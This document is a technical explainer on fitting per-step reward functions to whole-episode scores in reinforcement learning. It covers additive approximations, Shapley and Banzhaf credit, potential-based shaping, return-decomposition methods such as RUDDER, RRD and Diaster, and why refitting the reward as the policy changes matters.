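With uniform data, action 0 at the first step scores 0.5 on average, because a bad second action follows it half the time. Action 1 always scores 0.6. At the second step, action 0 scores 0.8 on average and action 1 scores 0.3. The overall average is 0.55, so the best additive approximation gives (1,0) a score of 0.6 + 0.8 − 0.55 = 0.85. An agent that maximises this approximation chooses (1,0) and gets 0.6 instead of the predicted 0.85, although (0,0) would have given it 1.

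The best sum explains 51% of the variance here but only 1% in the ten-step task, where it still ranked the right trajectory highest. The share of variance explained is therefore a poor guide to whether a surrogate reward is safe to optimise. It reflects the average error over the data, but safe optimisation requires the sum to be right about the best trajectories.

The last column uses different data, in which the second action is 0 in 90% of episodes, independently of the first. Starting with 0 then usually leads to a good result, so the best sum is highest for (0,0). This holds whenever the second action is 0 more than 60% of the time. An agent that moves towards the better second action and then refits its reward could therefore escape the trap, provided it still sometimes tries 0 at the first step (a section below covers repeated refitting).

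In the matching game, the score is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 if they differ. With uniform data, each action at each step scores 0.5 on average, so there are no main effects. The best additive approximation is therefore the constant 0.5, which gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another.

Slightly uneven data can make things worse. Suppose the agent picks action 1 with probability 0.6 at the first step and 0.4 at the second. The fitted reward then favours 0 at the first step, because the second action is usually 0, and 1 at the second step, because the first action is usually 1. The best sum predicts a score of 0.72 for choosing 0 and then 1, but these actions don't match, so optimising the fitted reward lowers the agent's actual score from 0.48 to 0.

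*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) handles this kind of game by adding terms for pairs of actions. It assigns credit in teams of agents that act in turn and share one score. It represents each agent's action as a row of zeros with a single 1 and fits the team's score by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. This approximates the best sum under the policy that collected the data. Any bias in the credits comes from the part of the score that the regression fails to capture. In simulated teams of 16, the mean squared error of the credits was 30 times lower than when every agent received the team's score as its credit. So an additive fit can be very useful for credit assignment when interactions are modest.

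For interactions, they use a game based on XOR ("exclusive or"), the opposite of the matching game, and show that pairwise terms let the regression assign credit there too. The number of terms grows quickly. Sixteen agents with two actions each need 32 single-action terms and 480 pairwise terms. A surrogate reward r_θ(s,a) can't include a pairwise term unless the state at the later step records the earlier action, which requires state augmentation again.

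Correlations between steps can also hide the problem. Suppose a task has two steps that must both succeed, and the recorded agent then presses a "done" button if and only if both did. The reward network's input includes the button press but not the history. A reward of 1 for pressing the button then fits every recorded score exactly, but an agent trained on that reward will press the button whether or not the two steps succeeded.

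### What the best sum leaves out

For the two-step success metric, the best sum plus the residual gives back the metric exactly:

a_1·a_2 = p² + p(a_1 − p) + p(a_2 − p) + (a_1 − p)(a_2 − p).

Marichal and Mathonet prove that any function of independent yes/no inputs has an expansion of this kind. It has one term for each subset T of the inputs, equal to a coefficient times the product of (x_i − p_i) over the inputs in T. The general version, for inputs of any type, is called the functional ANOVA or Hoeffding decomposition. The terms are uncorrelated, so each subset of steps accounts for its own share of the metric's variance. Keeping only the constant and the single-input terms gives the best sum, and adding the two-input terms gives the best approximation with pairwise terms.

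This explains why the ten-step success metric is so hard to approximate. At p = 0.5, each of the 1,023 non-empty subsets of the ten steps accounts for an equal share of the variance. Ten of these subsets are single steps and 45 are pairs, so adding every pairwise term raises the share explained from 1% to only 5%. Explaining more than half requires terms that involve up to five steps.

Pairwise terms can also make the approximation fall when an input succeeds, even if the true function never does. Hammer and Holzman give the best quadratic approximation of x_1·x_2·x_3, which has coefficients of −1/4 on each input and +1/2 on each pair. Changing one of three failures to a success lowers its prediction from 1/8 to −1/8. The best linear approximation is less accurate, but a success never lowers its prediction.

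The interactions depend on the data as well. Marichal and Mathonet work through a majority vote of three, which is also the metric for a task where at least two of three steps must succeed. The coefficient for a pair of steps is 1 − 2p, where p is the success probability of the third. If the third step usually fails, the task usually requires both of the others to succeed, so their interaction is positive. If it usually succeeds, one more success is enough, so the other two are substitutes and their interaction is negative.

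### Banzhaf and Shapley values

Game theorists have studied the same problem since the 1950s. A cooperative game assigns a score to every subset of a group of players, and the question is how much each player contributes. Here the players are the steps, and each subset is a possible set of successful steps.

The *Banzhaf index* of a player is the average change in the score when that player joins a uniformly random subset of the others. In a game that a team either wins or loses, it is the probability that the player turns a loss into a win. Hammer and Holzman prove that the index equals the player's coefficient in the best linear approximation of the game. In the ten-step success metric, a step changes the score only if the other nine all succeed. That is one of 512 equally likely subsets, so the step's index is 1/512, the same as the fitted reward at p = 0.5.

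The *Shapley value* divides the full team's score among the players by averaging each player's contribution over all the orders in which the team could assemble. In the ten-step task the players are interchangeable and the full team scores 1, so each gets 1/10.

The Shapley value is also a least-squares fit, a result that Hammer and Holzman quote from Charnes and colleagues. Unlike in the Banzhaf fit, the values must add up exactly to the full team's score, and errors on different subsets have different weights. With ten players, a subset of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. Hammer and Holzman show that if the weights are equal but the values must still add up to the full team's score, the fit can assign a nonzero value (−1/12 in their example) to a player who has no effect on the score.

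Marichal and Mathonet connect the two values by showing that the Shapley value is the average of the fitted coefficients over all success probabilities p between 0 and 1. In the ten-step task, the coefficient is p⁹, which averages to 1/10. The Shapley value is therefore a compromise between agents of every skill level, while the ordinary least squares fit is specific to the agent that produced the data.

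The Shapley reward gives the correct total for a perfect trajectory but can be far off for others. With a reward of 1/10 per success, nine successes out of ten add up to 0.9, although the true score is 0. If each step succeeds half the time, the mean squared error is about 0.27, against 0.001 for the best additive approximation. Both rewards favour more successes, so they lead to the same policy when perfection is possible, but the Shapley sum would be a very poor forecast of the score.

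### Counterfactual Shapley credit

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the Shapley value to single trajectories, with the actions as players. To measure the contribution of a set of actions, the method replaces them with choices from a baseline policy, simulates what would have happened, and subtracts the simulated outcome from the observed one. Wherever the two runs coincide, the method reuses the observed random events so that luck cancels out. The credits of all the actions add up to the observed outcome minus the outcome when every action comes from the baseline policy.

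These credits depend on the baseline. In one experiment, an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in 13 steps, all of which must be right. Against a random baseline, the credits are nearly equal but taper off after the door, because a random agent sometimes reaches the goal from there. If the baseline instead walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because the baseline would have taken them anyway.

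Li and colleagues turn credits into a reward function by averaging them over all the trajectories in which the agent takes action a in state s. If the steps are independent and the baseline is the current policy, this average equals the step's main effect. Counterfactual Shapley credit and least squares on the agent's own data then produce the same per-step reward, up to a constant.

The averaging also makes the totals inexact, even when the environment's state records everything. Suppose a task has two actions at each of two steps. After action 0 at the first step, the second action determines whether the outcome is 1 or 0. After action 1, the outcome is 0.9 whatever the second action is. A uniformly random policy gets 0.7 on average. On the best trajectory, the two credits are −0.075 and 0.375, which add up to 0.3, the correct difference between its outcome and 0.7. But the averaged reward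 for starting with action 0 is −0.2, because it includes the trajectories where the second action was bad. The best trajectory's rewards then total 0.175, while those of a trajectory starting with action 1 total 0.2. An agent that maximises these rewards would therefore start with action 1 and get 0.9 instead of 1.

Li and colleagues state a theorem that their rewards preserve the optimal policy, which this example seems to contradict. Their proof compares gradients at the current policy, so it does not cover rewards computed once and then frozen. Their algorithm recomputes the credits as the policy changes, which fixes the problem in the example because starting with 0 becomes the better choice once the agent has learned the good second action.

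The method worked well on a chain of up to 25 steps where every action had to be correct and quitting early gave a smaller reward. It was the only method tested that still learned reliably beyond ten steps. However, it used 16 simulated reruns for every real episode, and it was not the best method when all simulation was counted. Least squares needs much less computation because it uses only trajectories and their scores.

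### Different rewards with the same totals

Even a perfect fit determines only each trajectory's total reward. In the two-step success example, adding 100 to every first-step reward and subtracting 100 from every second-step reward changes no total, so the loss stays the same.

The state allows much more freedom than this. Let Φ be any function, usually called a *potential*, that assigns a number to each state. *Potential-based shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Without discounting, these additions telescope over an episode to the potential of the last state minus that of the first. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) set the potential to zero at terminal states. If the potential also has the same value k at every starting state, all totals fall by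 k, so they stay the same when k is zero.

For example, suppose a robot earns 1 for delivering a parcel, and let the potential be 1 while it carries a parcel and 0 otherwise. After shaping, the robot earns 1 for picking up the parcel and nothing for delivering it, but it loses 1 if it drops the parcel or the episode ends before delivery. The total reward is unchanged. If a designer added the pickup bonus but forgot the drop penalty, the robot would repeatedly pick up and drop the same parcel.

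Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, prove that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and trace some well-known failures of hand-made bonuses to rewards that lack this form. Conversely, they prove that without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment.

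A reward of the form r_θ(s,a) does not depend on the next state, so if transitions are random, it can include only the expected potential of that state. Expected returns still shift in the same harmless way, but the totals of individual trajectories change, and so does the least-squares loss. The ambiguity is therefore largest when the action determines the next state. Limited data adds to the ambiguity. Ren and colleagues point out that there are far fewer scored trajectories than individual transitions, so some rewards fit the scores well but are of little use for guiding a policy.

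Skalse and colleagues' general criterion is that such ambiguity is acceptable if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Ranking policies by expected undiscounted return and exact policy optimisation both meet this criterion if the rewards differ only by shaping with a potential that is zero at the start and end. Shaping lowers the value of each state, and of every action in it, by the state's potential, so the advantage of one action over another stays the same.

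Discounting can make the choice between per-step rewards with the same totals matter. Many return-decomposition methods fit an undiscounted sum and then train the agent with a discount factor. Suppose two ten-step plans have totals of 1 and 0.95, and γ is 0.9. If the fitted reward puts each plan's total at the last step, the discounted returns are 0.39 and 0.37, and the agent picks the better plan. Another reward with the same totals might put the second plan's total at its first step. That plan's return is then 0.95, so the agent picks it even though it is worse. Using the discount factor in the fitted sum, or training without one, avoids this.

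The learned reward may also fail if the environment changes to allow transitions that never occurred in the environment that produced the data. The fit does not constrain the rewards for those transitions, so their values can be arbitrary.

The choice can also affect how fast an agent learns. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang et al., 2026) trains a language model to coordinate everyday plans, such as splitting a bill, with a partner who has private information. The score arrives at the end of the conversation. After each turn, the model states the plan it would record at that point, and the method checks that plan against the private facts. The method uses the result as a potential, so each turn that improves the plan earns a reward without changing the total for the conversation. The trained model succeeded on 28.3% of the test tasks, compared with 25.0% for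 a model trained with the same algorithm on the final score alone and 20.4% before training. The gap between the two trained models is 8 tasks out of 240, so it could easily be due to chance.

Finally, the non-uniqueness limits what we can infer from a single learned reward. A large r_θ(s,a) may mean that the step was important, or only that the fit assigned it reward that could equally well have gone to another step. Differences in advantage between actions in the same state are safer to interpret, because shaping leaves them unchanged.

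## Training a reward network by return decomposition

*Return decomposition* methods fit per-step rewards to whole-trajectory scores. The best additive approximation assumes unlimited data, but in practice there are far fewer scores than steps, so many rewards fit the scores, including some that are of little use for training a policy. The methods differ mainly in what they use besides the data to choose among these rewards. The plain version minimises the squared-error loss from the previous section and relies on the network to generalise sensibly. It is slow because each score requires the network's output at every step of the trajectory.

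### Rewards from changes in a prediction

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues introduced return decomposition in *RUDDER* (2018). Their method uses an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of it. After each step t, the network predicts the final score from the trajectory so far. The reward for the step is the change in this prediction:

r_t = Ĝ_t − Ĝ_{t−1}, with Ĝ_{−1} = 0.

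This is the telescoping sum from the section on exact rewriting, with a prediction of the final score in place of the score so far. The rewards add up to the last prediction, so adding that prediction's error to the last reward makes the total equal the actual final score.

In the two-step success task from the previous section, each step succeeds half the time. After the first step, the prediction is 0.5 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, so a first success receives a reward of 0.5. A second success then adds 0.5, and a second failure adds −0.5. If the first step failed, the second step can't change the prediction, so its reward is 0. The rewards sum to the correct total for all four trajectories.

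Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, writes the LSTM's loss as two squared errors:

(Ĝ_{T−1} − R)² + λ · (average over t of (Ĝ_t − R)²),

with λ = 0.5 in his implementation. With the first term alone, the network could wait until the last step to predict anything, and the whole reward would land there. The second term pushes each prediction towards the average score of the episodes that begin the same way. If the predictions reach those averages, the later rewards add up to zero on average, whatever has happened so far. An agent can then judge an action by its immediate reward, as long as it goes on behaving like the policy that produced the data.

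RUDDER's guarantee depends on *return equivalence*. Two decision processes that differ only in their rewards are strictly return-equivalent if every episode has the same return in both. Every policy then has the same expected return in both, so the same policies are optimal.

However, the reward for a step depends on the history. In the example, a second success is worth 0.5 after a success and 0 after a failure. *RUDDER* handles this by adding information to the state, such as the reward accumulated so far, much as Nägele and colleagues add a memory h_t. Without the extra information, a critic can only average over histories, which makes a second success worth 0.25 and a second failure −0.25. The totals for zero, one and two successes are then −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, which is the best additive approximation from the previous section. The same happens for any metric if the steps are independent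 and the predictions are accurate, because averaging the change in prediction over histories leaves only the step's main effect.

RUDDER can also be slow to learn. Selvakumar tested it on a small watch-repair task in which the first decision determines a return that arrives 50 steps later. RUDDER needed an average of 3,327 episodes to converge over 20 runs, while his own method, which first uses statistical tests to find which parts of the state the actions influence, needed 1,532. Ren and colleagues also found that RUDDER performed worse than their method on simulated robots. They attribute this to the difficulty of predicting far ahead and to RUDDER's need for fresh trajectories from the current policy.

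### From equal shares to random samples

*Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) describes IRCR, a much simpler method that needs no prediction model. IRCR gives each state-action pair the average score of the trajectories that contain it. In continuous environments almost no pair occurs twice, so in practice each step gets the rescaled score of its own episode, and the critic does the averaging.

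If the steps are independent and the state includes the step number, this average equals the overall mean plus the step's main effect. IRCR then ranks actions in the same order as the best additive approximation. When steps depend on each other, IRCR can credit an action for the effects of other actions that tend to occur with it. Suppose the agent can take or skip each of two actions, where the first adds 1 to the score and the second subtracts 0.1. In the data, the agent takes the first action in half the episodes and makes the same choice for the second 90% of the time. Episodes with the second action then score 0.8 on average and those without it score 0.1, so IRCR rewards the second action even though it lowers the score. A least-squares fit recovers the true values of 1 and −0.1 because it estimates the effects of both actions together.

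Ren and colleagues' *randomized return decomposition*, or RRD, lies between these two methods. It picks a random set I of K distinct steps from an episode of length T and predicts the score from those steps alone:

L_K(θ) = E[(R(τ) − (T/K) Σ_{t∈I} r_θ(s_t,a_t))²].

Scaling the sampled sum by T/K makes it equal to the full sum G_θ on average. The error under sampling is R − G_θ plus the difference between G_θ and its sampled estimate. When this error is squared, the cross term averages to zero because the estimate is unbiased, so the expected loss is the ordinary loss plus the variance of the estimate.

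That variance follows from a standard formula. The mean of K numbers drawn without replacement from T numbers has a variance of Var/K · (1 − (K−1)/(T−1)), where Var is the variance of the T numbers. The estimate is T times such a mean, so

L_K(θ) = L(θ) + E[T² · Var(r_θ) · (1/K) · (1 − (K−1)/(T−1))],

where Var(r_θ) is the variance of the fitted rewards within one episode. For example, suppose four steps have rewards 0, 0, 0 and 4, and K = 2. Half of the possible pairs include the 4 and give an estimate of 8, and the others give 0. The variance is 16, which matches the formula (16 × 3 × 1/3). Rewards of 1 at every step have the same total and no variance, so RRD prefers them unless the scores of other trajectories contradict them.

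With K = T the extra term vanishes, which leaves the plain least-squares loss. With K = 1 the network has to predict the whole score from one step. If all episodes have the same length, the best it can do is

r(s,a) = E[R(τ)/T | (s,a) ∈ τ],

which is IRCR's reward divided by T.

When steps are independent, minimising the loss in the intermediate cases gives each step an equal share of the mean score, E[R]/T, plus K/T times the step's main effect. With K = 64 and T = 1000, RRD keeps only 6.4% of each main effect. The ranking of actions is the same for every K, but the sum of the rewards is a very poor forecast of the score. A running robot's steps are far from independent, though. A fast episode is fast at most steps, so its rewards vary little from step to step and the penalty probably removes much less.

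The training loop alternates between the reward and the policy:

1. Run the current policy for one episode and store the trajectory with its score.
2. Draw a few stored trajectories and pick K random steps from each.
3. Take a gradient step on the sampled loss.
4. Train the policy on stored transitions, with r_θ as the reward.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then collect another episode.

By default, each update uses 64 steps from each of four trajectories, so it needs 256 network outputs instead of the 4,000 needed for four full episodes. The agent uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from a replay buffer. SAC discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, but the fit uses an undiscounted sum, which is the mismatch described in the previous section.

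### Tests of the variance penalty

Ren and colleagues tested RRD on tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, in which robots mostly have to run forward. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps. The standard tasks give a reward at every step, but here the agent received only the total, at the end of the episode. Over 30 runs per task, RRD generally learned faster than RUDDER, IRCR and two methods that learn rewards in other ways, and ended with better policies. The learned reward for a step correlated strongly with how far the robot moved forward in that step.

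An unbiased version of RRD estimates the variance penalty from the same K steps and subtracts it from the loss. It did worse than the default version in most tasks, presumably because the penalty helps to choose among the many rewards that fit the scores.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate this effect because, as Ren and colleagues point out, the penalty can also make the gradients less noisy. Training on full episodes would have removed the penalty without adding sampling noise, but it needed more computing resources than their set-up allowed.

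Varying K gave similar results. The experiments used values from 1 to 128 with a fixed 256 steps per update, so a larger K meant fewer trajectories. Larger values generally worked better, but above 64 the gain was marginal except on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner whose episodes never end early. The penalty therefore seems useful when small but harmful when large.

RRD performed best on three of four Atari games, which can be long (a single game of Pong can last over 20,000 steps). IRCR performed best on the fourth, RoadRunner. Ren and colleagues suggest that IRCR had an advantage there because it doesn't have to learn a reward from images.

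### Scoring stretches of a trajectory

RRD's network sees one step at a time, while RUDDER's reads the whole prefix but has to predict a distant outcome. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, look for a compromise. Their method, Diaster, trains a recurrent network f to score any stretch of a trajectory. It cuts each episode at a random point c and asks the two parts to add up to the score:

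(f(τ_{0:c}) + f(τ_{c:T}) − R(τ))².

One label can serve for every possible cut, and each cut divides the credit between only two parts. If c = 0, the first part is empty and f has to predict the score of the whole trajectory. A second network then learns an ordinary per-step reward from the differences:

(r_θ(s_t,a_t) − [f(τ_{0:t+1}) − f(τ_{0:t})])².

Lin and colleagues note that f can be any function of a stretch, not only a sum over steps, but the second network turns the result back into a sum. If the steps are independent and the state includes the step number, unlimited data again yields the best additive approximation, for the same reason as with RUDDER.

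They also tried giving the agent the differences directly. Performance fell in all four tasks, which they attribute to the rewards depending on the history. Their agent saw only the current state, so the result doesn't show how well the differences would work for an agent with a memory.

On seven MuJoCo tasks with five runs each, Diaster beat RUDDER on all seven and learned faster than RRD and IRCR on most. It was slightly behind both on HumanoidStandup. Lin and colleagues also varied the number of cuts on four tasks. With no cuts, f is trained only to predict the final score, so its values for shorter stretches are unconstrained. With a cut after every step, the loss becomes the plain least-squares fit. Neither extreme performed acceptably, and one or five cuts worked best.

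Diaster's theoretical guarantee is weaker than return equivalence. Lin and colleagues prove that the expected total of the learned rewards equals the expected score, but only for the policy that produced the data. They also argue that the optimal policy stays nearly the same, but this argument assumes that the score is a sum and can fail otherwise, as the final part of this section shows.

### Prior knowledge about the steps

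Another way to choose among the fits is to assume that similar steps deserve similar rewards. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, express this with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel determines how strongly the function's values at two inputs correlate. A common choice is

k = σ_f² · exp(−d²/2ℓ²),

where d is the distance between two state-action pairs, σ_f² is the variance of the rewards around their mean, and ℓ is the distance over which correlation fades.

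The mean of the process is a neural network μ_θ(s,a), which supplies the agent's reward. Since nobody observes the individual rewards, the method constructs a target for each step by subtracting the predicted rewards of all other steps from the score:

r̃_i = R(τ) − Σ_{t≠i} μ_θ(s_t,a_t).

It then minimises

½(r̃ − μ)ᵀK⁻¹(r̃ − μ) + ½ log det K,

where K contains the kernel values for every pair of steps, plus a noise term on the diagonal. The first part measures the fit and the second penalises overly flexible kernels. If K is the identity matrix, the loss is the ordinary squared error times T/2.

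Xiao and Yu argue that the kernel pools the prediction errors of related steps. But when the method computes its targets, r̃_i − μ_i is the error of the whole episode, which is the same for every step. The kernel therefore only determines how much each step's reward changes to correct that one error. Suppose an episode has two nearly identical steps and one that resembles neither. Each of the similar steps has about half the weight of the third, whereas plain least squares gives all three equal weight. This weighting may well be useful, since it keeps a long stretch of similar steps from receiving most of the correction.

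The method learned faster than RRD, IRCR and plain SAC on four MuJoCo tasks with five runs each, and its lead was largest on HalfCheetah. Xiao and Yu chose these four because they consider some MuJoCo tasks unsuitable for modelling correlations, so the results may overstate the method's advantage. Of the three kernels tested, the one above did best on three tasks and worst on Walker2d. The number of operations in the matrix calculation grows with the cube of the episode length, reaching about a billion for 1,000 steps.

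*Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-Existent* used Gaussian processes to infer immediate rewards from delayed ones. In seven of nine games, its agent did at least as well as one trained on the true immediate rewards. A later paper nevertheless describes its work as the first to use Gaussian processes for reward redistribution.

A language model can supply more specific knowledge. In LaRe, the method of Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reward*, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads a description of the task and writes a function φ(s,a) that computes a few relevant quantities. For HumanoidStandup these include the height of the torso, its stability and the size of the torques. A small network f_ψ then turns them into a reward by least squares:

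E[(R(τ) − Σ_t f_ψ(φ(s_t,a_t)))²].

The language model writes five versions of φ and merges them into one. The method then runs the code on random states and returns any errors to the model until the code runs without them. Without this check, only 0% to 40% of the functions ran, depending on the task.

φ is meant to remove details that could distort the fit. Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that must find a hidden button to open a door, in a room with a light switch that is easier to reach. Early in training, many successful episodes also have the light on, so a network that takes the light as input may learn to reward it. This can't happen if φ leaves the light out. On HumanoidStandup, φ reduced 376 state variables to between five and six on average, and the average correlation between a variable and the true reward rose from 0.20 to 0.49.

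The rewards were also much more accurate. On HalfCheetah, the average error per step was 0.7, compared with 9.6 for plain least squares and 10.7 for the unbiased version of RRD. Different per-step rewards can add up to the same total, so some of these errors may be harmless. LaRe did better than the other decomposition methods on the four MuJoCo tasks tested, and on some tasks it did better than an agent trained on the true per-step rewards. Qu and colleagues attribute this to factors such as stability, which the true reward leaves out.

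Part of LaRe's advantage comes from information that the other methods never receive. For example, the HumanoidStandup description given to the language model includes an instruction to avoid excessive torques. Qu and colleagues also designed a new task, so that GPT-4o could not rely on its memory of well-known ones. In this task, three agents spread out to form the largest possible triangle while avoiding obstacles. LaRe again beat the other methods and roughly matched training on the true rewards.

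### Benchmarks that hide a sum

The main experiments with RRD, Diaster, LaRe and Xiao and Yu's method all take a task with a reward at every step, hide those rewards, and give the agent only their total. The metric is therefore exactly additive, and the interaction residual is zero. Good results show that a method can recover the hidden terms of a sum from few labels, which is hard and useful, but they give little evidence of how it would handle a worst-step score or a Sharpe ratio.

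This design may also bias the comparison between methods. A network restricted to sums has an advantage when the return is a sum, while RUDDER's predictor has to learn that structure from the data. With a non-additive metric, RUDDER's flexibility could become an advantage.

The game from the previous section, where the best additive approximation picks the wrong actions, illustrates this. The table gives the total reward each method assigns to each trajectory, assuming uniform data and perfect training.

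| Actions | True score | IRCR divided by T (RRD, K = 1) | Least squares (RRD, K = 2) and Diaster | RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.6 |

IRCR also ranks (1,0) first, so it leads the agent to the same mistake as least squares. RUDDER's totals are exact, but a critic can use them only if the second state includes the first action. Otherwise the critic averages over histories and produces the values in the least-squares column.

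Qu and colleagues ran one test with a non-additive metric, in which the agent scored 1 if HalfCheetah's final distance exceeded 500 and 0 otherwise. LaRe again did better than the other methods. This is only a mild departure from additivity, because the score depends only on a total. Rewarding forward motion at every step is still a good strategy, and Qu and colleagues measured success by the distance travelled. A metric that depends on the worst step would be a harder test.

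*Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) trains a transformer, which can compare all the steps of an episode with each other. For rewards that depend on the history, it recommends positional encoding, which gives the network the order of the steps, but its experiments don't use it. Order may matter less than this advice suggests. The minimum, the all-steps-succeed metric and the Sharpe ratio don't depend on the order of the steps, so a network can compute them without knowing it, though it still needs to combine information across steps.

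Two models are worth fitting to the same scored trajectories before training a policy. The first predicts each score as a sum of per-step rewards, while the second can combine steps in any way. If the second model is much better at predicting the scores of new trajectories from the policy that generated the data, the metric is probably far from additive on this data. A small difference in accuracy is less informative, because a sum can fit most of the data well and still rank the wrong trajectory first.

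## Refitting the reward as the policy changes

The best additive approximation depends on the policy that produced the data, so a reward fitted once goes out of date as training changes the policy. Most return-decomposition methods therefore keep refitting it. Ren and colleagues describe this loop as a way to progressively improve the reward's approximation of the true objective. With a non-additive metric, refitting can improve the approximation only up to a point, because it cannot remove the interaction residual. But it may be enough for the reward to give the direction in which to change the current policy, without being accurate for all trajectories at once. A reward that does this for one policy, and roughly for others close to it, is a *local surrogate*.

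### Why a local fit can give the exact gradient

Write S(τ) for the sum Σ_t ∇log π_φ(a_t|s_t). The policy gradient from the first section is then

∇E[R(τ)] = E[R(τ)·S(τ)].

S is itself a sum over steps, and each of its terms depends on one state and action only. Now suppose r_θ is the least-squares fit to trajectories from the current policy. Its error, R − G_θ, is uncorrelated with every function of a single step, so it is also uncorrelated with S, which has a mean of zero. Therefore E[(R − G_θ)·S] = 0, and

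∇E[R] = E[G_θ·S] + E[(R − G_θ)·S] = E[G_θ·S].

The last expression is the policy gradient of an agent with the fixed reward r_θ. At this policy, training on the surrogate changes the policy in exactly the same direction as training on the metric, even if the surrogate explains only 1% of the metric's variance.

The matching game, which rewards two equal actions, shows that this result holds only locally. When the probabilities of action 1 at the two steps are 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.48. Following the fitted reward at first raises the score, which reaches 0.50 when both probabilities are 0.5. If the agent continues on the same reward, the score returns to 0.48 at probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, then falls to 0 when the reward is fully maximised.

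The derivation needs on-policy data, meaning trajectories from the current policy. Ren and colleagues fit their reward to all the experience the agent has collected, so its error is uncorrelated with S under a mixture of old policies rather than under the current one. Weighting each old trajectory by how much more likely it has become under the current policy would correct this, but in long episodes a few trajectories would get nearly all the weight.

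The reward network also needs enough capacity, but it doesn't have to represent every function. The derivation only requires that adding a small multiple of any component of ∇log π_φ(a|s) to the reward can't improve the fit. So the network needs all the information the policy uses, including any step number or memory, and enough flexibility to make those adjustments. A penalty on the rewards can break this condition. If the steps are independent, the variance penalty in randomized return decomposition is harmless because it only shrinks the gradient by a factor of K/T, but in general it can also change the gradient's direction.

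Finally, the fit and the agent must use the same discount factor.

### Compatible critics and the natural gradient

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) proved this argument for critics in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, before return decomposition was introduced. They fit a function f_w(s,a) to the expected return after each action, using the states and actions that the policy itself visits. The function is *compatible* with the policy if its derivative with respect to its parameters w equals ∇log π_φ(a|s). Its errors are then orthogonal to the policy gradient, so the gradient computed from f_w is exact.

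Sutton and colleagues also prove that an agent converges to a point where the gradient is zero if it refits f_w completely after every policy update and its steps shrink suitably. That point isn't always a good policy. In the matching game, the gradient is zero when both actions are random, but that policy scores only 0.5 out of a possible 1.

The simplest reward that satisfies the capacity condition is r(s,a) = w·∇log π_φ(a|s). Peters, Vijayakumar and Schaal (2005), in *Natural Actor-Critic*, estimate w by regressing each episode's return on S(τ) and a constant J:

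R(τ) ≈ J + w·S(τ).

(Their version discounts both sides.) Because S averages zero, the solution is

w = E[S·Sᵀ]⁻¹ · E[R·S].

The fitted weight vector w is the *natural gradient*, which is the policy gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. That matrix measures how strongly each parameter affects the policy's behaviour. The agent updates its policy by adding a multiple of w to its parameters, so the weights of the fitted reward also give the direction of the update. Peters and colleagues assume a return made of per-step rewards, but the regression uses only one number per episode, so it would work with any R(τ).

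The regression needs at least one more episode than the policy has parameters. This is manageable for a robot arm whose movements can be described with few parameters. In *Applying the Episodic Natural Actor-Critic Architecture to Motor Primitive Learning*, Peters and Schaal (2007) started a seven-jointed arm from a demonstrated swing, and it learned to hit a ball properly after about 200 to 300 attempts. A network with a million parameters would need over a million episodes for a single update. Larger policies therefore need a reward network that generalises from fewer episodes, and the gradient is then only approximate.

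After each policy update, the method discards some or all of its old statistics. Peters and colleagues compare this kind of fit to approximating a parabola with a straight line, where the slope depends on whether the data comes from the left branch, the right branch or both. They see this dependence as a source of variance, but it also makes a local surrogate work, because the agent needs the slope at its current position.

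Fitting the reward doesn't by itself make the gradient estimate more precise. If the agent uses the same episodes to fit r_θ and to estimate the gradient, least squares makes the errors in those episodes exactly orthogonal to S, so averaging G_θ·S gives the same estimate, with the same noise, as averaging R·S. Fitting helps when the agent then weights each action only by the rewards that follow it, or uses the fitted rewards to train a critic.

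### Where refitting leads

Two small games show what repeated refitting can and can't correct. In each, the agent makes two choices, and the second state does not record the first. Game A is the one where the best sum led to the wrong actions. Its scores are 1 for (0,0), 0 for (0,1), and 0.6 for both (1,0) and (1,1). Game B scores 1 for (0,0), 0.9 for (1,1), and 0 for the other two. The table gives the fitted first-step reward for action 1 minus that for action 0.

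| Probability of action 1 at the second step | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.30 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

In game A, a uniformly random agent gets a slightly higher reward for action 1 at the first step, which is the mistake from the earlier section, and a much higher reward for action 0 at the second. If the agent takes small gradient steps and refits the reward after each one, the probability of action 1 at the first step rises only from 0.50 to about 0.51. By then the probability of action 1 at the second step has fallen to 0.4, and action 0 now gets the higher reward at the first step too. The agent goes on to learn (0,0), which has a score of 1.

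An agent that fully maximised the first reward would go to (1,0) before refitting. It could still recover if it tried the other action, say, 5% of the time at each step. In the new data, action 0 at the first step would have an average score of 0.95, against 0.6 for action 1. Without this exploration, the agent would have no data on action 0 at the first step and would stay at 0.6.

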